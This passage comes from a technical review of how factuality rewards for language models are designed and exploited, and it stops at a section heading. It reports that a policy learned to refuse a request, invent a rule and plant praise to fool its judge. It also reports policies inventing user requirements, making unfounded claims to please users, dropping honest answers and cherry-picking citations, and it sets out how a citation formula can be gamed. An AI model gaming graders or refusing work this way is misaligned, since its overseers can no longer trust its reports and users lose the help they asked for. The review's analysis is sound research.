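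The researchers suggest giving faults more weight as a remedy, but they did not try it. For factual errors, this would make the reward depend more on the grader's ability to spot false claims. A rubric can include a check for them, but it doesn't supply the evidence needed to identify them.

### Judges that reason before they score

In the previous experiments, longer reasoning sometimes helped the judge and sometimes left it just as easy to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how a judge's reasoning affects a policy that trains against that judge for a long time in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied general answer quality, not factuality.

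The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained policies based on three small models against the Qwen3 judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold judge to score the results.

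| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

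A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it in training. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet policies learned to exploit the 14B judge. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it. Longer reasoning worked better than short reasoning. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring was easier to exploit than one that wrote about 200, and neither worked as well as the judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

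When Liu and colleagues read the answers from the most successful Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had learned to refuse requests and then argue that refusing was correct. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning therefore looks like a solution only if we go by that judge's scores alone.

For example, one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal, followed by an invented rule banning that exact request. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected about 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and adding rules against this trick did not help.

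The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, this policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on a second set of questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the second set. It added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met but the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements.

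The test's prompt for programming and mathematics questions instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. This did not protect GPT-4.1 as it had Zhou's judge, probably because GPT-4.1 still had to make an overall assessment, which text planted in the answer being judged can influence.

The reasoning judges probably imitated the gold judge so closely that they shared its weaknesses, so a policy that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. The experiment can't show that reasoning judges produce better answers, because the policy with the best scores had stopped answering.

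A factuality reward might block this trick fairly easily, since a refusal contains few claims to credit and a program could remove text that addresses the judge. The timing is more worrying because the exploit took over even later than in Su's run. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

### A critic that names one likely error

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid checking every claim by training a second language model, the critic, to pick out one that is probably false. An external program, the validator, then checks only that claim. The result determines the rewards for both the critic and the model that wrote the claim.

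| Validator's verdict on the named claim | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | 1 |
| True | 1 | 0 |

The policy therefore learns to write answers in which the critic can't find an error, and the critic learns where the policy's current errors are. A perfect critic would name a false claim whenever there was one. The policy would then earn 1 only when every claim was true, as with the all-or-nothing reward, but without a check on every claim.

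One biography in the paper shows what the critic learns. Before training, it flagged the true statement that Amina Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, with the explanation that the prayer took place in a church hall.

Wu and colleagues trained models to write biographies of exactly four or eight sentences and compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim. They also tried ArmoRM, a learned reward model. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

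| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's method needed less than a fifth as many checks because it proposed four claims per biography, whereas an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims. The reduction should be larger for longer answers, and it was somewhat smaller for four-sentence biographies. The advantage in precision is small, and the test covered only 50 people. But the critic also scored higher in three repeated runs with Qwen3-4B (0.831 on average against 0.793) and in a test on medical conditions (0.955 against 0.945).

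The critic has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, Qwen3-4B reached about the same precision as with a trained one (0.825 against 0.817), but the number of correct facts it wrote fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With the trained critic, that number rose to 21.6. The model had apparently learned to avoid the frozen critic's objections partly by saying less, even though the number of sentences was fixed.

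The validator matters just as much, because a critic can guide what the validator checks but can't replace the evidence it provides. When random verdicts replaced the real ones, precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the original model's 0.619.

This becomes a problem when the validator lacks the evidence to judge a claim. The validator first confirms that the claim the critic named appears in the biography, so the critic can't earn a reward by inventing an error. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia and must return true or false even when the evidence is missing, so it will probably mark a true claim as false if Wikipedia doesn't cover it.

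A validator that checks claims against Wikipedia can reject true facts that Wikipedia omits. This also happens when every claim is checked, but a critic has an incentive to look for such facts, because it earns as much by naming one as by naming a false claim. The policy then learns to leave them out. Counting undecided claims as true would let the policy earn reward with claims too obscure to check. Training could also skip claims that the validator marks "undecided", which would give the policy no signal about them. Wu and colleagues did not test either option, and they measured precision with the same Wikipedia check that they used in training, so their results can't show how often its verdicts were wrong.

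### Reward models that give unfamiliar facts low scores

A learned reward model needs no search while the policy trains, but it has to score unfamiliar facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that it gives these facts scores like those attached to unfamiliar examples in its own training data.

They showed this by training reward models to predict whether answers to quiz questions were correct. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. If all of them were wrong, it gave low scores to unfamiliar answers, including correct ones.

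Kang and colleagues argue that scores that are too high do more harm. Their reward for long answers adds 2 points for a true fact and subtracts 3 for a false one. If a fact has probability *p* of being true, including it adds on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Suppose the policy is considering facts that are true 30% of the time. Including one should cost 1.5 points on average. If the reward model treats them as 80% likely to be true, including one earns a point instead, and training teaches the policy to add more. If the reward model underestimates true facts, the policy loses some detail but doesn't learn to write falsehoods.

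The remedy is to build a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to what it doesn't know. The recipe is fairly simple:

1. Train the base model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Have it write answers to many prompts.
3. Score those answers with a fact-checking program.
4. Train a copy of the same base model to predict the scores.

When the base model writes about something outside its knowledge, it usually gets the facts wrong. The reward model has the same knowledge, so the unfamiliar claims in its training data are mostly false, and it learns to score unfamiliar claims low. Answers from a stronger model would contain many true claims outside the reward model's knowledge, which would train it to score unfamiliar claims more leniently.

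The experiments used Llama 2 7B to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The comparison reward model, which learned from GPT-3.5's answers, greatly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The policy trained with the conservative model wrote far fewer false facts and about as many true ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model before reinforcement learning gave a fictional town and other details, some of them wrong. The policy trained with the conservative model wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

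The comparison doesn't fully isolate familiarity, since GPT-3.5's answers also differ from Llama's in style. A conservative reward model also inherently discourages true facts outside its own knowledge, so it is better at keeping a policy within its existing knowledge than at rewarding new knowledge. If the policy later learned more, for example from a search tool, the reward model would need new training data to recognise the added facts.

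### Rewarding a model's internal signals

A probe can recover information that a model's answers don't reflect, as in the logic-puzzle experiment. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire use such probes as a reward. They trained the probes on the activations of the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT, using labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced after searching the web. The probes therefore learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations, at much lower cost than running Gemini itself.

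One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy sees the claim again in a separate prompt and has to keep, retract or correct it. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is

probe's score × legibility × relevance,

where the original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance. Multiplying the scores means that a correction earns little if it pleases the probe but is unreadable or off topic.

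The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by inserting corrections while the policy was still writing. This made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction. Corrected or retracted claims accounted for another 13 points, and the remaining 10 came from training, which made the policy's ordinary answers less prone to hallucination. The untrained model achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so roughly half of the improvement required no reinforcement learning.

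The trained policy's answers contained an average of 63.4 claims, against 63.6 before training, so its own 10% reduction did not come from saying less. Inserting corrections lowered the average to 59.1. The probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations, and the policy properly fixed or retracted only 58% of those.

The probes' main advantage is cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. When the researchers sampled 256 corrections for each hallucination, the one selected using the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the one selected by asking Gemma to grade its own corrections.

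Whether the signal stays reliable during training depends partly on which model's activations the probes use. If they use the policy's activations, training could change those activations without making the text more accurate. Prasad and colleagues instead calculate the reward by running the text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. The policy could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score as true, a weakness shared by any judge without a reference.

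The study found no sign of this. The share of successful corrections and retractions, as graded by Gemini, increased during training. Reading the trained policy's activations worked about as well for choosing corrections as reading the frozen model's, although the researchers tested this in only one run. But training lasted 360 steps, while the refusal strategy in the reasoning-judge study took off only after about 700. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would have appeared to improve. The researchers acknowledge that further training could still teach the policy to evade the probes.

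A developer can avoid this risk by using an internal signal only to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose such a signal for rubric rewards. The policy writes answers with the rubric provided, and they measure how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it.

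In their four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't help in choosing a stopping point. The measure needs no outside judge, but it depends on the same rubric as the reward. It can show that a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric, but it can't detect the long, error-prone answers that the rubric rewards even when applied correctly.

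## Scoring statements that no check can settle

A grader that looks for evidence often finds none for or against a statement. The statement may be too vague to test, hedged, or about something that no available source mentions. The reward can count it as false, leave it out of the score, or count it as true. This choice affects whether a policy learns to be specific, to hedge or to be vague.

### One sentence under three rules

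Suppose a policy is writing a biography of a little-known chess player. It has made nine claims so far, and the evidence supports eight of them. Its best guess, which has a 60% chance of being right, is that she won her national championship in 1987. It could write any of these sentences:

- Specific: "She won the national championship in 1987."
- Hedged: "She may have won the national championship in 1987."
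- Vague: "She made her mark on the chess world."

The grader has a source that settles the date, so it will mark the specific sentence as either supported or refuted. The table shows the biography's average factual precision with each sentence added. Without a tenth sentence, precision is 0.89.

| Tenth sentence | Count as false | Leave out | Let pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
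| Hedged, if the grader ignores "may have" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Hedged, if the grader finds it unverifiable | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Vague | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

If unverifiable claims count as false, a sentence too vague to check scores as badly as an error, so the specific guess is better. But hedging never helps under this rule, even when the policy is uncertain. The rule also penalizes true facts that nobody has documented. If no source mentioned the championship, the specific sentence would score 0.80 even if it were true. The policy can still avoid the penalty with an uninformative sentence that can be checked, such as "She played competitive chess", which the evidence will almost certainly support.

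If the grader ignores unverifiable claims, a vague sentence doesn't affect precision. A specific claim again raises expected precision only if its chance of being supported is above the current precision, here 89%. A policy that is usually right therefore has more reason to avoid a guess with a 60% chance of being supported than a policy that is usually wrong.

Letting unverifiable claims pass rewards vagueness. The vague sentence scores higher than writing nothing, and higher than the specific sentence unless the policy is certain to get the date right. Adding ten such vague sentences would raise precision from 0.89 to 0.95. False details also pass if no source covers them, so they score as high as documented facts.

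### The rules that existing rewards use

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims from an answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in enough detail to check against a reliable source. FActScore and SAFE try to verify every claim, but Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that not every claim can plausibly be proven true or false.

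Once VeriScore has extracted a claim, however, it switches to the first rule and counts the claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing. In the chess example, the vague sentence would leave precision at 0.89, while mentioning a true but undocumented championship would lower it to 0.80. The reward therefore favors vague sentences when the policy can't predict which facts the search will cover. In a manual audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore agreed with the two human checkers' shared verdicts on 84% of claims. But the audit also counted claims that the evidence didn't settle as unsupported, so this figure doesn't show how often VeriScore rejects true claims.

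The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues penalizes only contradictions, so unverifiable claims pass. Because the reward is all or nothing, padding an answer with vague sentences doesn't increase it. But in an otherwise faultless answer, the specific guess about 1987 would lower the chance of full reward to 60%, while the vague sentence would leave it at 100%.

How many statements go unchecked depends on the documents. The researchers found these by searching the web with an existing answer to each question, and dropped questions with fewer than three usable pages. The pages are therefore likely to cover what that answer discussed, so a policy is less likely to be contradicted if it brings up something else. The researchers accept that the pages may miss some information, but expect them to be enough to identify most false answers.

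### When an unchecked answer pays more than a checkable one

Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles to show that a model can stop reporting a verdict it still represents internally. They also worked out when this happens. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and judges whether it is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm.

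A model that answers "correct" gets a reward of *b* without any check. A model that answers "buggy" gets *r* if the input it supplies makes the function fail, and nothing otherwise. When the function is buggy, the model is certain to get *b* for falsely answering "correct", but gets *r* for honestly answering "buggy" with probability *p*, its success rate at finding a failing input.

If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group for a buggy function are "correct", the average reward is expected to be

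(k · b + (n − k) · p · r) / n.

Subtracting this from the expected reward for each answer gives the expected advantages:

"correct": ((n − k) / n) · (b − p · r)

"buggy": (k / n) · (p · r − b).

The group's composition changes the size of the advantages but not their direction. In every mixed group, the update favours honesty on average if *p · r* is greater than *b*, so the rule is

p · r / b > 1.

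Before reinforcement learning, one of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time. If a confirmed bug and an unchecked "correct" earned the same reward, an honest attempt would earn on average only 0.735 times as much as the false answer. For the honest attempt to earn more on average, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" (1 / 0.735).

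Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school arithmetic. In the logic puzzles, answering that a statement follows from the given facts and rules earned a reward even without a proof. In arithmetic, "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward. They counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest answer in at least 60% of the relevant cases, and as collapsed if it did so in 20% or fewer. Of the reward ratios at which all runs ended the same way, the table shows those nearest the threshold.

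| Task and model | p | All runs collapsed at p·r/b = | All runs survived at p·r/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
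| Arithmetic | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, although the rule has no fitted constants. The threshold for programs is uncertain because runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Most of the figures in the last two columns also come from a single run.

These experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including the division would lower the first logic model's threshold to equal rewards (r = b), so the 1.36 figure doesn't apply to every version of GRPO.

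### Why training moves the threshold

Honesty survived in some runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1, because the models got better at the honest task. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step logic puzzles, honesty at first declined in all four runs, since the unproved verdict earned more reward. It recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which pushed the ratio above 1. At 0.93, honesty survived in only one of two runs, and at 0.80 it survived in none. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before it stops making honest attempts.

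To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The probability of a reward equaled the model's initial success rate, so the average reward started out the same as with the checker but didn't rise as the model's work improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs survived with the checker and none with the lottery. A developer who calibrates only the average reward would miss this difference.

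The questions on which the unchecked answer is right also affect training. On correct programs, "correct" deserves its reward, but learning to say it there makes the model say it more often on buggy programs too. The fuller condition is

p · r / b > 1 + κ,

where *p* is now weighted towards questions on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from the other questions. This pull is strong early in training and fades as the model settles on those questions. Runs with a ratio just above 1 can therefore get worse before they improve, and a developer who judged them by their first few steps might stop them too soon.

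### Paying too much for the checkable answer

Conversely, raising the reward for confirmed bugs makes the models label programs "buggy" more often, including programs that have no bugs. Using measurements taken before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this tendency would start to outweigh the benefit at a ratio of about 2.2.

| Model and ratio | Correct programs called correct, before training | After 100 steps |
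|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, p·r/b = 2 | 80% | 79% |
| Phi-3.5, p·r/b = 2 | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, p·r/b = 3 | 80% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5, p·r/b = 3 | 74% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the two models caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, so a developer who looked only at those programs would have thought the reward was working well. Wrongly calling a program "buggy" never earned any reward, and the damage came from updates on other programs.

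Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward and cutting it once the model has improved. On the two-step puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, measured by the original success rate. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. They tested the schedule only on logic puzzles, where too high a reward had done little harm. On programs, the initial high reward would have to stay below the ceiling.

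### How far the rule applies to factual writing

These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that open-ended tasks are untested. Still, the choice between a specific and a vague sentence has a similar structure. If unverifiable claims pass, a vague sentence earns the same reward as a supported specific one, so the ratio is *p*, which is below 1 unless the policy is certain. For the 60% guess about 1987, a supported date would have to earn 1.67 times the reward of a vague sentence to break even. Counting unverifiable claims as false sets *b* to zero, which removes the problem for untestable sentences but not for safe, uninformative ones.

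Training may be less likely to lead to honest answers in factual writing than in bug finding, because practice can make a model better at finding bugs but is unlikely to teach it a date it never learned. Rewarding specific claims too heavily might also teach a model to give exact dates for events whose dates nobody recorded, much as the code models learned to report bugs in correct programs.

### Vague language after preference training

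The evidence on real prose comes mostly from training on people's preferences, or on predictions of them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues studied models trained to please the users of a simulated shopping assistant. After training, the models used more "weasel words", which are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say". The increase was 26.8% in the shopping scenarios and about 10% on two other sets of prompts.

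Vague qualifiers became more common in the shopping scenarios, but the models did not become more open about their uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B had no information about a feature the user wanted, it expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. Its unfounded claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The counts of weasel words are less certain than those of false claims. A language model labelled them, and when people labelled the same kinds of text, they agreed little more than chance would predict. It is also unclear how much harm weasel words do. Before training, they were associated with slightly worse purchases, but after training they had no detectable effect. True but misleading statements did much more harm.

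Reward models may contribute to vagueness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to questions about language-model research to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They then compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the comparisons, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

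Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism in the training data because they are harder to falsify. They did not test this explanation, and the vague answers also touched on more topics, which may in itself have raised their scores from the reward models. The researchers partly fixed the problem by taking training pairs in which neither answer was vague, making the rejected answer vague, and training the reward models to keep preferring the other one. The models' disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

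### How judges score expressions of uncertainty

Unlike a vague answer, a hedged one such as "She may have won in 1987" still gives the reader a date to check. LLM judges have often marked hedged answers down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Five judges then compared the answers with a reference. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

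| Judge | Correct answers, plain → hedged | Wrong answers, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |

Every judge except GPT-4-turbo was less likely to accept an answer if it was hedged, whether the answer was right or wrong. A policy trained against one of those four judges would get more reward by leaving out the hedge, even when it was very uncertain. GPT-4-turbo slightly favored hedged answers, also regardless of correctness.

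Some of the phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a strict judge might reasonably have seen no answer. But on a sample of 100 questions, human judges were nearly as accurate with hedged answers (87.0%) as with plain ones (87.3%).

The penalty for hedging was larger when a judge compared two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. These judges are old, and newer ones may do better. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) still lists the penalty among the known biases of judges that only read text, but its own experiments concern a different bias.

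The two kinds of bias could reinforce each other. A reward model that favours broad claims and a judge that penalises hedges would both score a confident generality above an honest "probably 1987". Other research gives little support to the idea that training simply makes models hedge more. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models tend to use decisive wording and hedge little.

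### Whether factuality rewards increase unfalsifiable claims

No published study appears to have measured whether vague, hedged or otherwise unfalsifiable statements become more common when a policy trains on a factuality reward. The algebra suggests that they could, and several papers warn of it, but the usual measurements would miss an increase. Amatya and colleagues report length, irrelevant claims and refusals for five factuality methods, but not vagueness. VeriScore's precision score can't reveal an increase either, because it leaves out unfalsifiable statements.

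In the biographies that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested, a policy trained on the contradiction-only reward made far fewer unsupported claims than it had before training. This is evidence against the worst case, in which the policy learns to invent obscure details. The policy could still have become vaguer, since an evaluator that extracts factual claims may skip a sentence like "She made her mark on the chess world".

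### Honest hedges and evasive ones

A grader can't tell from the words "may have" whether the policy is uncertain or is only avoiding a penalty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) treats a hedge as faithful if it sounds about as certain as the model is. A language model extracts each assertion and rates how decisive it sounds, on a scale based on how people interpret words such as "possibly". The method then compares this rating with the original model's uncertainty, which it estimates by using another model to check whether the original model's answers contradict one another.

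In the chess example, if a policy names 1987 in six of ten sampled answers and other years in the rest, "probably 1987" is a reasonable way to express its confidence. If all ten answers name 1987, "may have won in 1987" understates the policy's confidence, and a reward that lets hedged claims pass would be a likely cause. Comparing the wording with sampled answers requires extra samples and doesn't test whether the date is right, so a policy that always gives the same wrong year would still count as faithful if it stated that year with confidence.

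Vague sentences can also pass this test. All ten samples might agree that the player made her mark on the chess world, so the confident wording would match the policy's apparent certainty even if the policy had no information about what she won. To reward honest hedging, a grader therefore also has to check that the sentence makes a claim specific enough to be wrong. It can then check the claim without the hedge and use the result to score the stated confidence. This requires rewarding calibration as well as truth.

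## Rewarding citations

A policy can cite a source for each claim, so that the grader only has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. This takes less work than an open search for evidence and gives users something to check, but it also lets the policy choose the evidence the grader uses to judge it.

### Four things to check

A citation reward can check up to four things:

1. The cited source exists.
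2. The source supports the sentence that cites it.
3. The sentence needed a source. A sentence that needs one and has none should lose credit.
4. The cited sources, taken together, fairly represent the available evidence.

A grader can do the first three checks one sentence at a time, but the fourth requires identifying what the answer left out.

Suppose researchers have run five equally good trials of a herbal extract for insomnia. In the first, people who took the extract slept 20 minutes longer than people who took a placebo. The other four found no difference. A user asks whether the extract works, and the policy answers: "In a randomized trial, people who took the extract slept 20 minutes longer than people who took a placebo [Trial 1]."

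The trial exists, it reports that result, and the sentence needs a source, so the answer passes the first three checks. Its factual precision is 100%. The answer will still mislead the user because it omits four of the five trials.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Developers first trained models to cite sources so that human graders could check answers more easily. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser, collect passages and write an answer that cited them. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, each shown with its passages. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

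*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, which made the first check almost automatic by letting the model quote only word for word from documents it had retrieved. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best systems passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

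The reward model for GopherCite received the quote but not the document it came from, so that it would have the same information as a user. This also meant that it couldn't penalize a quote that the document's next paragraph contradicted.

A supported answer could also be false. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters were instructed to reject answers they knew to be false, but their comments suggest that they noticed the problem and still marked such answers as supported.

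Better raters would solve only part of this. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page says that Red Bull can't make wings grow, a truthful answer has nothing to quote, while a false answer can quote the company's slogan. A reward for quotable support then favours the false answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a small part of their brains, because someone had written an article debunking it.

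WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 without the browser. WebGPT could choose its own searches, and its raters had instructions to look for trustworthy sources. Either may help explain why it did better than GopherCite. WebGPT still sometimes quoted unreliable pages.

Both teams also expected selective citation. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would "cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing", and said there were already signs of this.

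### DR Tulu's citation reward

Later researchers replaced the human rater with a language model and wrote the checks into a formula. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research agent, first released in November 2025, that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports. The agent's main reward comes from rubrics that a language model writes and revises during training, and a separate reward covers citations.

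Each citation in a report contains the identifier of a snippet, which is a passage that one of the search tools returned. The first term of the citation reward measures how many of these identifiers are real:

valid identifiers = cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet / all cited identifiers.

This term is zero if the report cites nothing.

The second term scores the report's claims one by one. For a claim with citations, a judge reads all the cited snippets together and rates their support for the claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). It also rates their relevance as 1 or 0. For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needed one. If it did, support is 0, and if it didn't, support is 1. Relevance is 1 in both cases. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings:

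claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance).

| Claim | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited snippets fully support it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited snippets partly support it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited snippets are relevant but don't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited snippets are irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No citation, but it needed one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

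The complete reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × valid identifiers.

This covers the first three checks, but a policy could exploit it. A report earns 0.4 for valid identifiers even if no snippet supports a claim. The judge rates a claim's snippets together, so one good snippet may hide several irrelevant ones.

Adding obvious statements that need no source also raises the score. If a report makes four cited claims and the snippets fully support only two of them, the average claim score is 0.5 and the reward is 0.7. Adding four such statements raises the average to 0.75 and the reward to 0.85, although the two unsupported claims remain.

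The rubrics may catch some of these tricks. Shao and colleagues mention that if the policy starts copying retrieved text word for word, the model writing the rubrics can add a criterion that penalizes copying.

### How the reward treats contrary evidence

The one-sentence answer about the herbal extract gets the maximum citation reward of 1, because its identifier is valid and the snippet fully supports the claim. If the policy adds "Four other trials found no difference" and cites all four, but one of the snippets cuts off before the result, the judge rates the support as partial and the new claim scores 0.67. The average falls to 0.83 and the reward to 0.90.

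If all four snippets had included the results, the fuller answer would have scored 1, the same as the one-sided answer. Once an answer has a perfect score, adding contrary evidence can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

The judge for this reward reads only the snippets that the report cites, so a policy that retrieved the four unfavourable trials and left them out would lose no reward. If it searched only for evidence that the extract improves sleep, it might never retrieve them. DR Tulu also gives a small reward for searching, but this counts searches, up to three, regardless of the query.

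The rubrics could partly fill this gap. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for each question. During training, another model adds criteria after comparing the policy's answers and the searches behind them. If either model finds the four unfavourable trials, it could write a criterion requiring the answer to mention them.

Such a criterion has to be specific, because a judge might decide that the one-sided answer satisfies a vague one like "discusses the evidence". Searching seems to make criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the initial criteria based on a search stated a specific fact, compared with 22% of those a model wrote without searching. They did not test whether the rubrics reduced selective citation, which they list among the possible harms of research assistants.

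### What DR Tulu's results show about citations

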